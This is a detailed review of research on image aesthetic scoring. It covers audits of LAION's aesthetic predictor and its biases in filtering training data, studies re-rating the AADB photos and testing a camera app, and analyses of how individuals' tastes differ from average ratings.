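A threshold of 4.5 removes about half of the pictures, while 6.5 keeps about one in 3,800. These thresholds are meaningful only for the second version of the predictor. With the first version, about 2.5% of English-captioned pictures scored above 7, a hundred times the share that reached 6.5 with the second. Small errors also matter a great deal near the top, because raising the threshold from 6 to 6.5 cuts the number of pictures by a factor of 19. An accidental half-point bonus for photo-like pictures could account for most of the pictures that pass.

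Stable Diffusion's developers used the lower thresholds. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page lists the training stages for version 1. The first stage, of 431,000 steps, had no aesthetic filter. The developers then trained for another 515,000 steps on pictures scoring above 5, and made later version 1 releases by training that model further with the same threshold. The filters also removed small pictures and those that probably had watermarks. For version 2, the developers started from scratch and filtered from the beginning, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. The threshold was 4.5, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*.

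Other researchers have used the 6.5 list to fine-tune generators, test training methods and build new datasets. It also became an informal standard for high quality, so Taylor and colleagues used 6.5 as the main threshold in their audit. Their results apply to the strictest version of the filter, which would have had a milder effect on Stable Diffusion's own training data.

### Which captions pass the filter

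For the first part of the audit, Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the 6.5 list with those in the 4.5 list. They measured the difference with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log( share of 6.5+ captions with the word / share of all captions with the word )

A PMI of 0 means that a word is equally common in both lists. A positive PMI means that pictures with the word in their captions are more likely than average to reach 6.5, and a negative PMI means that they are less likely. "Latino" and its variants had a PMI of −0.95. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. With natural logarithms, the word is 0.39 times as common in the 6.5 list as in the other, and with base 2 it is 0.52 times as common.

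Of the identity words tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI, appearing in 15,706 captions in the 6.5 list, about 2.5% of the total. Words for men, LGBTQ people, Jews and Muslims appeared less often than expected by chance, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians appeared more often. Some counts are tiny, with nine captions mentioning transgender people and none containing "non-binary".

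These numbers describe captions, and it isn't clear how well they describe the people in the pictures. "White" has the same PMI as "Latino" and appears in 9,617 captions, but many of those are probably about white dresses or white walls. Buschek and Thorp found that site owners often write image descriptions for search engines, so a caption containing "men" may belong to a photo of a shoe. To find out whether the predictor favours women, researchers would have to run it on portraits of women and men taken in the same way. The PMI comparison also leaves out the half of LAION-5B's English-captioned pictures that scored below 4.5.

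Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a male gaze, meaning the scores favour pictures made to please heterosexual men. Some of their data fits this interpretation poorly. Only three of the 1,923 nude paintings in the audit's third test scored 6.5 or higher, a much lower rate than for portraits.

The sources of the pictures changed too. The most common websites in the 4.5 list were mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. The 6.5 list had many more pictures from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, SmugMug and 500px. This would make sense for a model trained mostly on photographers' votes, although other people might also prefer these pictures to product shots.

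### Museum pieces

Taylor and colleagues next scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 (0.071%) scored 6.5 or higher, though this was still nearly three times the rate for LAION-5B's English-captioned pictures. The 177 included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. None of the 177 came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

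The audit attributes this to an "imperial gaze", in which western taste decides what counts as good art, and explains the Japanese prints by the west's long fascination with them. It also suggests that the predictor may simply favour flat, figurative pictures. The department figures can be used to partly test the two explanations.

| Department | Images | Median score | Share at 6 or more | Number at 6.5 or more |
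|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 4% | 49 |
| Drawings & Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
| European Sculpture & Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Greek & Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |
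| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas & Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |

Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score in the museum, and Islamic art reaches 6 more often than European sculpture does, which suggests that western origin is not the main factor. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The latter collection has 6,191 objects and no images scoring 6 or more. At the European sculpture department's rate it would have about two, so finding none is weak evidence of a further penalty for African or Oceanian work.

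The main division is between pictures and objects. A museum usually photographs a vase or a helmet against a plain background to show what it looks like. A contest voter might well give such a photo a 4, however beautiful the vase. If the predictor also gives it a 4, it has correctly estimated how a photographer would rate the photo, but it would be a mistake to treat that score as a judgment of the vase.

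This doesn't rule out a cultural bias among flat pictures. The Islamic department includes Persian manuscript paintings as well as ceramics and carpets, and none of its works reached 6.5, while 26 watercolours did. The published figures don't compare paintings from different cultures in the same medium.

### Street scenes and Picassos

The third test used 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Most were by western artists working between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès and 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both of whom painted Paris streets. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures scored that high, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did.

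In the audit's table, 539 of 4,602 cityscapes (12%) scored at least 6.5, the highest rate for any subject, but most of the 539 are by the same two painters. If all their pictures count as cityscapes, the rate for everyone else's is about 4%, close to the rates for landscapes (4%) and portraits (5%). So the predictor gives higher scores to something about these two painters' streets, perhaps the glowing lamps and wet pavements, rather than to cityscapes in general.

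The predictor seems to favour recognisable scenes in a conventional, attractive style, which fits the results better than Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that it measures photorealism. Less realistic styles do score lower, with medians of 5.50 for cubism and 4.96 for abstract expressionism. But impressionism has a slightly higher median than realism (5.89 against 5.87), Hokusai's prints have flat colours and dark outlines, and the museum's photographs have a lower median than its European paintings. Many of those photographs are old and may be faded, which could explain part of the gap.

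How much art passes the filter also depends on the threshold. Most pictures by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí would pass the threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion 1, since their median scores are 5.51, 5.22 and 5.17. More than half of the abstract paintings, which have a median of 4.94, would fail it, though most would probably pass at 4.5. In the museum, 15 of the 19 departments would lose more than half of their images at a threshold of 5. At 4.5, only Greek and Roman art and ancient West Asian art would lose that many.

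### Averaging, raters or the wrong kind of picture?

Most Picassos pass a threshold of 5 and almost none pass 6.5, although the raters, the averaging and the model are the same at both. Their near absence from the top list therefore results partly from setting such a high cutoff on a single score. A random sample of 27 pictures scoring at least 6.5, drawn from all three of the audit's collections, contained only landscapes or nature, cityscapes and people.

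Averaging might explain why Picasso scores lower than Cortès in the first place, which hard selection doesn't. Leder and colleagues found that people share little taste in abstract paintings, and when people disagree that much, most mean ratings end up near the middle of the scale. The abstract paintings on WikiArt do have middling scores, and none reached 6. A narrow pool of raters could produce the same result if photography hobbyists like abstract art less than other people do. A lack of suitable training pictures could too, since the predictor learned from photos, generated pictures and logos and had to extrapolate to paintings.

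The audit can't separate these three explanations because it contains no human ratings of the pictures it scored. Researchers could separate them by asking photography hobbyists and a broad sample of the public to rate the same WikiArt pictures. If the hobbyists rated the Picassos much higher than the predictor does, the predictor would be extrapolating badly. If the hobbyists' ratings matched the predictor's scores but the public's ratings were higher, the cause would be the narrow pool of raters. If both groups' average ratings were middling but many people in each group loved the pictures, the cause would be averaging.

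The kind of picture is the most likely explanation for the museum objects' low scores, since they affect European sculpture and armour as much as African art. The high scores for photographers' websites and conventional scenery could easily come from the narrow pool of raters. But knowing who the raters were doesn't show that other people would have rated the pictures differently. Offerman found no effect of raters' region on how much they liked pictures of buildings, though the samples were small and people from different regions may happen to agree about buildings.

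Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, rather than a better universal score, so that developers have to say which qualities they are selecting for. This would make the choice visible, but a filter that keeps only photorealistic pictures could be just as narrow as one based on a universal score.

### How much current generators depend on it

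The predictor is still included in IQA-PyTorch, a standard collection of image-quality measures, and in the benchmarking toolkit WIBE. Researchers also use it to judge generated pictures, for example by counting how many score above 6.5. If they trained the generator on pictures that the predictor had selected, a good result is partly circular.

The predictor's role in choosing training data is harder to establish. The team that built PixArt-Σ, a 2024 generator, used it to select pictures for an internal dataset. Buschek and Thorp write that Midjourney, a commercial generator, used the list of pictures scoring 5 or more, but they wrongly call it LAION's smallest list, so the claim needs a better source. Krea, another company in the field, has criticised the predictor. Among the 2026 projects that describe their methods, WeLM-Image and Intern Lumina U2 use other scorers, while Fine-T2I still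 uses an off-the-shelf aesthetic predictor.

Many developers disclose much less. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The description doesn't identify the filter or the models that made the synthetic pictures. A developer that has stopped using the predictor may still pass on some of its preferences if the synthetic pictures came from an older generator trained on LAION's filtered lists.

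## Asking new people about the same photos: the AADB re-rating study

A narrow pool of raters distorts an average only if other people would rate the same pictures differently. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) checked this by showing new people the photos in the Aesthetics and Attributes Database (AADB) and comparing their choices with the database's published scores.

*Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (Kong, Shen and colleagues, 2016) introduced AADB, a dataset of 10,000 Flickr photos that 190 paid crowd workers rated from 1 to 5. Each photo's score is the average of five workers' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The workers also marked whether each of eleven properties, such as lighting or colour harmony, made the photo better or worse. Before starting, they had to read instructions with examples of these properties and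 pass a test. Unlike AVA, AADB records which worker gave which rating.

The workers agreed moderately. Five workers rated all ten photos in each batch, and their agreement within a batch (Kendall's *W* of 0.53) corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.4 between two workers. The average of five workers' ratings has a reliability of nearly 0.8, by the formula for the reliability of a mean, but this applies only to people recruited in the same way.

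Kong and colleagues already suspected that a different pool of raters would produce different scores. Their model ranked AADB's photos with a correlation of 0.68 when they trained it on AADB, but only 0.32 when they trained it on AVA. They suggested that the raters had different tastes and that the photos differed, since AVA has more professional and heavily edited work. Asking new people to rate the same AADB photos removes the difference in photos as an explanation.

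### Kant, his critics and the mean rating

Goree and colleagues present their study as a test of an old dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that when people call something beautiful, they imply that everyone else should agree. He assumed that all rational people share the same capacity for judging. On this view, people disagree because personal interests, such as wanting the thing, affect their judgments. Anyone who set those interests aside would reach a judgment everyone could share.

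Goree and colleagues see the same idea in research on aesthetic scores, where the mean rating serves as the shared judgment. Personalised models use facts such as a person's age, personality or favourite subjects to predict how far their rating will deviate from the mean, then add that deviation to the mean.

Feminist philosophers object that supposedly universal standards come from particular people. Kant thought women had a natural affinity for the beautiful and men for the sublime, and Edmund Burke associated light skin with beauty. Carolyn Korsmeyer argues that standards of taste tend to reflect the preferences of people who already have cultural authority.

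The researchers predict that if the Kantian view is right, the average should fit everyone about equally well, and facts about the person and the photo should predict where someone departs from it. If the critics are right, the average should fit some people much better than others, and those facts should not predict which people it fits better.

These predictions follow only loosely from the philosophy. Kant denies that the universal validity of taste rests on "a collection of votes". *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste* points out that he also thought someone who finds a building ugly should not give in to "a hundred voices" praising it. If he meant only that people *ought* to agree, a survey showing that they don't cannot refute him. That reading is common, though *Universality Without Normativity* argues against it.

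Kant's argument also has a logical gap. According to *Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste*, if the shared capacity were enough to produce the pleasure, every object would have to please. If something else is also needed, people could share the capacity and still enjoy different things.

The critics' prediction is also odd. Korsmeyer names class, nationality and race as sources of bias, so we might expect these characteristics to predict whom the average fits. Finding that they have no effect would match the prediction that Goree and colleagues wrote down, but not Korsmeyer's explanation. The study is more useful as a test of how researchers use averages than as a test of Kant.

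### What 165 people chose

In late 2021, the researchers recruited people in the United States through university mailing lists and social media. They excluded 11 whose answers looked automated, leaving 165. Each person saw two photos at a time and chose the one they enjoyed more. Anyone who couldn't decide could answer that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the photos too different. Everyone compared the same 20 pairs, then about 80 pairs that nobody else saw. In total, they made 16,548 comparisons between 8,835 photos.

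The researchers used these choices to calculate a new score for each photo, with a method similar to those that rank chess players from their results. The new scores correlated only weakly with AADB's, at 0.27.

The researchers also used AADB's scores to predict each person's answers. If two photos' scores differed by more than 0.075, they predicted that the person would choose the higher-scoring one. Otherwise, they predicted one of the three undecided answers. They picked 0.075 afterwards because it gave the highest average accuracy. Even so, the predictions were right only 42.7% of the time, while random guessing among the three outcomes (first photo, second photo or undecided) would be right 33.3% of the time. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%, and for 12 people it was worse than random guessing.

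Goree and colleagues conclude that AADB represents some people's taste significantly better than others'. In a plain-language account, *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?*, Goree writes that the result mostly confirms the feminist critique, and that even an average of many people's views is not neutral.

### How much of the difference is chance

Chance alone would produce nearly all of that range. If the predictions were 42.7% accurate for every participant, the individual figures would still vary because each comes from only 80 pairs. Their standard deviation would be √(0.427 × 0.573 / 80), or about 5.5 percentage points. Among 165 people, the highest and lowest figures would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations from the average, at around 57% and 28%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Chance would also put accuracy below one in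 three for about seven people, compared with the actual 12.

There is some sign that people really differ. The researchers also tested a generic model trained on other Flickr photos. It was right 42.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between people. Removing the part due to chance leaves about 3.4 points. The model's true accuracy would then be between about 36% and 49% for most people, and below 33% for very few. These differences may partly reflect how often people gave undecided answers, rather than which photos they like.

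The study gives good evidence that an average predicts individual choices poorly, but much weaker evidence that it favours some people over others. An average can fit everyone about equally badly.

Goree and colleagues also used the new scores to predict people's answers. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 79%, and they conclude that no single set of scores would work well for everyone. This is likely, given other evidence that tastes differ widely, but their test adds little support. They had calculated the scores from the same answers they were predicting, which inflates the accuracy, and chance alone would again produce a range of about 29 points.

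Chance is also part of the reason the correlation was only 0.27. On average, each photo appeared in 3.7 comparisons, or about three if we leave out the 20 pairs that everyone saw. A good photo could easily get a low score by appearing beside three even better ones.

A rough calculation suggests that chance explains much of the gap between the observed correlation of 0.27 and a perfect correlation of 1, but not all of it. Suppose that two people's enjoyment of the photos correlates at 0.4, like the AADB workers' ratings, and that a photo's new score is just its average result in three comparisons, each with a clear winner. These scores would correlate at only about 0.55 with scores from an unlimited number of comparisons. AADB's scores also contain some chance, because each comes from only five ratings. Together, these effects would reduce the correlation between the old and new scores to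 about 0.5, even if both groups had the same average taste. The actual scoring method was more elaborate, so this is only a guide.

The rest may not be a difference in taste, because the two groups did different tasks. The AADB workers had just learned about lighting and composition, and they rated each photo's "aesthetic" while filling in a form about properties like these. The new participants only had to say what they enjoyed. When asked whether they relied more on the photos' content or style, 59 said content, 21 said style and 73 said both. One wrote, "I always pick the dogs". That person might agree with the AADB workers that a landscape is the better photograph and still choose the dog. Goree and colleagues acknowledge that changing the question would lower the agreement. They could have measured this effect by asking half of the participants the original question.

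The 20 shared pairs are much less noisy, with up to 165 answers each. In one of them, over 80% of people preferred the same photo. In another, AADB's workers had rated a photo of cows higher on average than a stark landscape, but more of the new participants chose the landscape. Comparing AADB's scores with the most popular answer for all 20 pairs would show more clearly how far the two groups differ. The answers can be downloaded from Indiana University's *Pairwise-Relabeled Aesthetics Attribute Dataset*.

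### Who disagrees, and whether personalisation helps

The researchers next looked for anything that predicted whether a person's choice would match AADB's scores. They tried age, gender, race, education and first language, along with the eleven properties in AADB and the objects that image-recognition software detected. All 155 variables together explained only 2.3% of the variation. None of the demographic variables had a statistically significant effect. People's choices matched AADB more often when the software detected a bear or a butterfly in one of the photos, and less often when it detected a rifle or a military uniform. With so many variables, about eight would look significant by chance, so other researchers would need to confirm results like these.

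The lack of a demographic effect isn't strong evidence either way. Most participants came from a mailing list at one university in the American Midwest, and there was very little for demographics to explain. If accuracy really varies by only about 3.4 points between people, knowing exactly how well the scores fit each person would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in whether individual predictions were right. Higashi's models of individual taste, fitted to several larger collections of ratings, did not encode people's self-reported demographics either.

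Goree and colleagues also tested an early personalised model, which starts from a generic model and learns a correction for each person. They gave it each person's answers to the 20 shared pairs and tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy did not change significantly, but the standard deviation of accuracy across people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points. This is far more than chance would produce, so personalisation improved accuracy for some people and reduced it for others. How well the personalised model worked for a person had little to do with how well the generic model had worked for them.

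The researchers suggest that the result depends on whether the 20 training pairs resemble the test pairs, and on whether the model's list of properties and subjects can describe a given person's taste. Or the model may have mostly learned how often each person answered "undecided". A model that always predicted "undecided" for someone would do well if that person rarely chose a photo and badly if they nearly always did. The result comes from one method with 20 examples per person, and other methods or more examples might work better.

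Goree and colleagues advise against using datasets such as AADB to evaluate personalised models, because the results depend so much on who took part. They recommend studies with specific groups of users instead. Some of the instability, however, comes from having only 80 test answers per person. A larger dataset can fix this, but more ratings per person would not make the raters more representative. Researchers have continued to build such datasets, including the one by Hayashi and colleagues. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) still describes a person's taste as a deviation from the public consensus, an approach that Goree and colleagues criticise.

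### A camera without a shutter button

According to Goree (2023), in *Towards a Theory of Evaluation for Aesthetic Phenomenon Problems in Computer Vision*, many phones record a short video when someone presses the button to take a photo, then keep the frame with the best aesthetic score. As of 2018, the score on Google's Pixel phones depended partly on faces and motion blur.

Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, made this kind of scoring obvious with a camera app that has no shutter button. The app scores the view once a second, plots the score on the screen, and saves a photo if its score is at least 10% above the average of the previous ten. The idea draws on Donna Haraway's argument that all knowledge comes from a particular viewpoint, which Goree and Crandall (2023) had connected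 with computer vision in *Situated Cameras, Situated Knowledges*. People using the app judge a model from their own viewpoint, instead of comparing its scores with strangers' ratings.

Users could switch between four models, which the researchers had also tested on AVA.

| Model | Basis of the score | Accuracy on high/low labels | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sharp edges | 60% | 0.05 |
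| B | Hand-designed measurements of colour, light and sharpness | 70% | 0.06 |
| C | Neural network of a 2014 design | 71% | 0.30 |
| D | Newer neural network | 74% | 0.47 |

B's accuracy is close to C's, although B could hardly rank the photos. Most AVA photos count as high quality, so a model can reach about 70% accuracy by nearly always answering "high".

Twelve students on three American campuses tried the app. Five used it in early 2023 and seven in October 2024, after some changes to the design. None had expertise in AI. They walked around taking photos with each model, then reviewed the results with a researcher.

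Seven of the students named C as a favourite and six named D, including four who named both. The later version of the app could show two models at once, and several students compared A and B as a pair with C and D. Most students therefore preferred the neural networks, C and D, but the votes can't show that C was the better of the two, which is what the researchers suggest.

The researchers attribute C's popularity to legibility, meaning that people could understand what the model responded to and that it behaved as they expected. Students called C "understandable" and "consistent". One found D "random" and another called it a "cop camera" because it seemed to react to red and blue vehicles. Each description comes from only one student, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models.

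There is better evidence that people had trouble interpreting the scores. Three students at first thought the app was lagging when it just wasn't saving any photos. About half talked about the models as if they had personalities, and one called B "stoic". B's scores varied little, so the students may have mistaken a narrow range of numbers for demanding taste. The researchers recommend putting all the models' scores on the same scale in future studies.

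A benchmark could have revealed some of the app's problems. For example, a separate test on portraits would have shown that A and B would not photograph the person in front of them, which four students noticed. Other findings depended on people putting the scores to use. Five students would rather have too many photos and delete the bad ones, while five would rather have too few. One student saw every photo as a starting point for editing, so a score for the unedited picture didn't measure what he cared about. Two wanted to trust the models' taste over their own. Two others objected to letting a program judge photos for them, and one complained that "this model used me".

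The same student asked for names such as "model nature" and "model bird" instead of letters, to make clear what each model measured. Taylor and colleagues propose replacing LAION's universal score with descriptive measures, which would meet much the same need. Goree, Domingo and Crandall recommend collecting ratings for a particular use, such as bird photography or party photos, and telling users about that limit.

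## How people's ratings differ: a comparison of ten datasets

An average rating can predict individual choices badly for different reasons. One person may like the same things as everyone else but care more about colour. Another may prefer close-ups when most people prefer landscapes. Their ratings can be equally far from the average, but the average is still a fair guide to the first person's choices and can be worse than guessing for the second's.

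Psychologists have mostly measured how much people disagree, without separating these cases. In 2006 Hönekopp proposed an index that compares taste differences with shared taste and leaves out random error:

index = taste differences / (taste differences + shared taste)

A second version of the index also counts strictness as a taste difference, since people who give higher marks may really enjoy the pictures more. Hönekopp found that taste differences and shared taste contributed about equally to ratings of faces. Leder and colleagues used the same index and put taste differences at 36% for faces and 74% for abstract paintings, or 44% and 79% with strictness included.

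Other researchers used different measures. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, analysed ratings by Australian twins, using only one twin from each pair for this analysis. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reviews two studies by Edward Vessel and colleagues.

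| Study | What the figure measures | Faces | Scenes or landscapes | Art or abstract images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, 2006 | Taste differences (index) | about 50% | – | – |
| Leder and colleagues | Taste differences (index) | 36% | – | 74% |
| Bignardi and colleagues | Taste differences and strictness, as a share of all variation | 44% | 35% | 69% |
| Vessel and Rubin, 2010 | Agreement | – | 46% | 20% |
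| Vessel and colleagues, 2018 | Agreement | 66% | 29% | 8% |

The rows don't all use the same scale, but in every study that compared them, people disagreed more about art or abstract images than about faces or scenes. In Vessel's later study, agreement about architecture was 12%, close to the figure for art. Brielmann and Pelli found slightly more shared taste for scenes than for photos of people, animals or objects.

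According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin's explanation is that real-world scenes mean similar things to different people, while abstract images don't. Vessel later suggested that judgments of faces and landscapes matter more in daily life, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

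Agreement of 8% means only that knowing one person's favourites barely helps predict another's. It doesn't support the institute's other claim, that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, because opposite tastes would produce a negative correlation. Low average agreement could come from unrelated tastes, or from a mixture of people who agree and people who are opposed.

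### Emphasis, reversal and quirks

To tell such cases apart, Higashi compared four models on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Six datasets contain judgments of faces, two of photographs, one of artworks and one of jokes. More than half of the raters judged jokes, and only 243 rated photographs.

Each model describes a picture by eight numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₈, which are the same for everybody, and predicts a rating from a weighted sum of them. For artworks and photographs, the model calculates these eight numbers from CLIP's output. Higashi put each person's ratings on a common scale beforehand, so differences in how strictly people rate don't affect the predictions.

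| Model | Predicted rating | What can differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ | Nothing about their taste |
| Emphasis | *a*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₈*w*₈*x*₈, with every *a* positive | How much each quality matters |
| Reversal | *v*₁*x*₁ + … + *v*₈*x*₈, with any *v* | Also which end of a scale they prefer |
| Quirks | the reversal model + *u* | Also a personal bonus or penalty, *u*, for each picture |

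A quirk might be liking a photo of a kitchen because it looks like your grandmother's.

An example with two qualities shows why the difference between emphasis and reversal matters. Suppose scenery runs from −1 (close-up) to 1 (landscape), and light runs from −1 (harsh) to 1 (soft). The average weights are 2 for scenery and 1 for light.

| | Weights (scenery, light) | Valley at dawn (1, 1) | Valley at noon (1, −1) | Pears by a window (−1, 1) |
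|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Light lover | 1, 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Close-up lover | −1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The light lover differs from the average only in emphasis. The average ranks their favourite photo first but puts the other two in the wrong order. In general, if each quality is scored so that most people prefer more of it, and one photo beats another on every quality, then everyone who differs only in emphasis will prefer that photo. This doesn't hold for the close-up lover, whose preference on scenery is reversed. A filter using the average would remove the pears first, even though they are this person's favourite.

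Higashi trained each model on nine tenths of the raters and tested it on the rest. The model estimated a profile of four numbers from some of each test rater's ratings, and this profile determined that rater's weights. It then predicted the rater's other ratings. If the reversal model predicts better than the emphasis model, people differ in ways that emphasis can't fully describe.

This test can miss reversals because the emphasis model sets its own eight scales. It can include the same quality twice, once in each direction, and give more weight to the second version for people whose preference is reversed. This partly happened with the art ratings. Higashi therefore also estimated each person's weights directly from their own ratings and compared them with the average weights.

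### Faces, artworks and jokes

The table gives results for the datasets most relevant to taste. The gains are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The last column counts people whose eight weights, taken together, point against the average.

| Dataset | Raters tested | Ratings used per person | Gain from emphasis | Further gain from reversal | Opposed to the average overall |
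|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Set (faces) | 2,501 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| SCUT-FBP5500 (faces) | 60 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0% |
| LAPIS (artworks) | 551 | 100 | 0.123 | 0.021 | 9.6% |
| EVA (photographs) | 175 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0% |
| AADB (photographs) | 55 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.003 | not reported |
| Jester (jokes) | 5,517 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.004 | unclear |

The other four face datasets record which faces seem similar, not which are attractive. For attractiveness, the best evidence against reversal comes from SCUT-FBP5500, where each person rated 5,500 faces. Forcing each person's weights to have the same signs as the average weights barely affected the predictions.

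The London Set is weaker evidence because Higashi had only 82 ratings per person for this check. The same restriction improved predictions there by 0.045 by suppressing noise, and that gain could hide some real reversals. The London raters also differed most over whether they preferred male or female faces, a preference that could plausibly be reversed in some people.

Higashi tried the quirks model only on faces. On London faces that were new to the model, it reached a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.44 for the emphasis model. A quirk about one picture gives no information about the next, so a model that learns quirks can easily do worse on new pictures. We don't know how much of people's disagreement about photos consists of quirks.

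LAPIS, which Maerten and colleagues published in 2025, contains 555 people's ratings of 11,723 artworks. The raters differed mainly in whether they favoured abstract or figurative art, which accounted for 64% of the variation in their weights. Most of them, and therefore the average, leaned towards figurative work, but 28% leaned towards abstract work.

These people are at one end of a single-peaked distribution of raters, not in a separate group. The average rater is 0.62 standard deviations from zero. If the distribution were exactly normal, 27% of raters would fall on the other side of zero, almost the same as the observed share. Higashi also simulated raters. The reversal model gained 0.032 when their weights varied gradually, but only 0.005 when a distinct 10% of them were reversed. The gain on the real data was 0.021, which is closer to the gradual case.

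LAPIS shows how averaging could contribute to low scores for abstract paintings, like the ones the LAION predictor gives, even when a sizeable minority of raters tends to like such paintings.

Higashi uses the jokes to argue that weak agreement doesn't imply reversal. A joke's average rating explained only 8% of the variation in ratings, yet the reversal model added almost nothing. But a simple method that predicts a person's ratings from other people's improved the correlation by 0.10, nearly twice the gain from emphasis. Higashi's models therefore missed much of how people differ about jokes, and could have missed reversals too.

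### Landscapes and still lifes in two photo datasets

EVA contains 4,070 photos from AVA in six categories. 1,094 people rated them, and each photo has at least 30 ratings. Unlike AVA, EVA records who gave each rating. Higashi used the ratings from the 175 people who had rated at least 100 photos.

On the scale where these raters differed most, 29% were on the opposite side from the average. They tended to prefer still lifes and close-ups, while the majority preferred landscapes and architecture. People usually agree about landscapes, among other subjects, so a minority can have the opposite preference even when agreement is fairly high.

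The 29% figure applies to one scale, which accounts for 40% of the variation in people's weights. Nobody in EVA had preferences opposite to the average overall, so someone who prefers still lifes may agree with most people about light or sharpness. The average would mislead them mainly when they choose between different subjects.

Higashi's description of what the minority likes comes from the 44 people with the most reversed weights overall, who may not be exactly the same people as the 29%. The 44 rated landscapes and architecture lower than other people did, and still lifes and close-ups higher. The difference was about twice as large for landscapes as for the other two. These ratings are only lower or higher relative to other people's, so they don't show that anyone dislikes landscapes.

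Most EVA raters' scores could be predicted about as well when their weights were allowed to differ from the average weights only in size, not in sign. This restriction didn't reduce accuracy on average, but it lowered the correlation by more than 0.02 for a quarter of the raters. That share is only a rough figure, because it fell to between 12% and 21% when Higashi redrew the eight scales.

The reversal model added 0.020 in EVA but only 0.003 in AADB, the Flickr dataset rated by paid workers. The real gap is probably smaller, partly because EVA's figure is for photos the model had never seen, while AADB's is for photos in its training data. On EVA's training photos, the gain was 0.016. It fell to 0.010 when Higashi cut the number of EVA raters to 68, the number in the AADB analysis. The uncertainty range for AADB extends to 0.007. With a larger version of CLIP, AADB's gain rose to 0.005 and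 was statistically significant, while EVA's was 0.013. The reversal model seems to help in both datasets, but less in AADB.

Higashi could not establish why. The datasets differ in their rating scales, the number of ratings per photo and the choice of photos. A preference for one subject over another would be easier to detect in EVA, which has balanced categories, than in a miscellaneous set of Flickr photos.

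AADB's raters may also have been more alike. Of the 190 workers, 68 supplied 94% of the ratings, and all of them had passed the same entry test. A photo's average rating explains 46% of the variation in AADB's ratings and 26% in EVA's. AADB's figure is too high because each average comes from only five ratings, including the one being explained. Correcting for this lowers it to about 35%, which still indicates more agreement than in EVA.

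None of the models explains much of the disagreement about photos. For unseen EVA photos, predictions from the population's average taste correlated at 0.43 with a person's ratings, and the reversal model reached about 0.46. This raises the variation explained from 18% to 21%. When two photos scored almost the same on average, the reversal model picked the one a person preferred 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

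The rest could be random error, quirks, or qualities that eight numbers derived from CLIP don't describe. Higashi repeated the analysis with two other sets of image features, and the reversed share in EVA stayed between 24% and 29%. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one version of CLIP, but it comes from only 175 people.

### The same artworks, rated by other people

Hayashi and colleagues had 129 people rate 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks. The original raters were mostly Europeans from the general public who had answered an open call. The new raters, mostly from one institution's mailing list, were nearly all Japanese or Chinese, and their ratings differed from each other much less than the original raters' did.

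| | LAPIS raters | Hayashi and colleagues' raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from emphasis | 0.123 | 0.028 |
| Further gain from reversal | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Opposed to the average overall | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Preferred abstract to figurative art | 17% | 7% |

Neither sample size nor training data explains this difference. When Higashi cut LAPIS to 129 raters with 227 ratings each, the gains were still 0.093 and 0.022. A model trained on LAPIS raters gained only 0.043 from emphasis when applied to the other group, while one trained on that group gained 0.085 when applied to LAPIS raters. The cause could be culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale, but two samples aren't enough to tell which.

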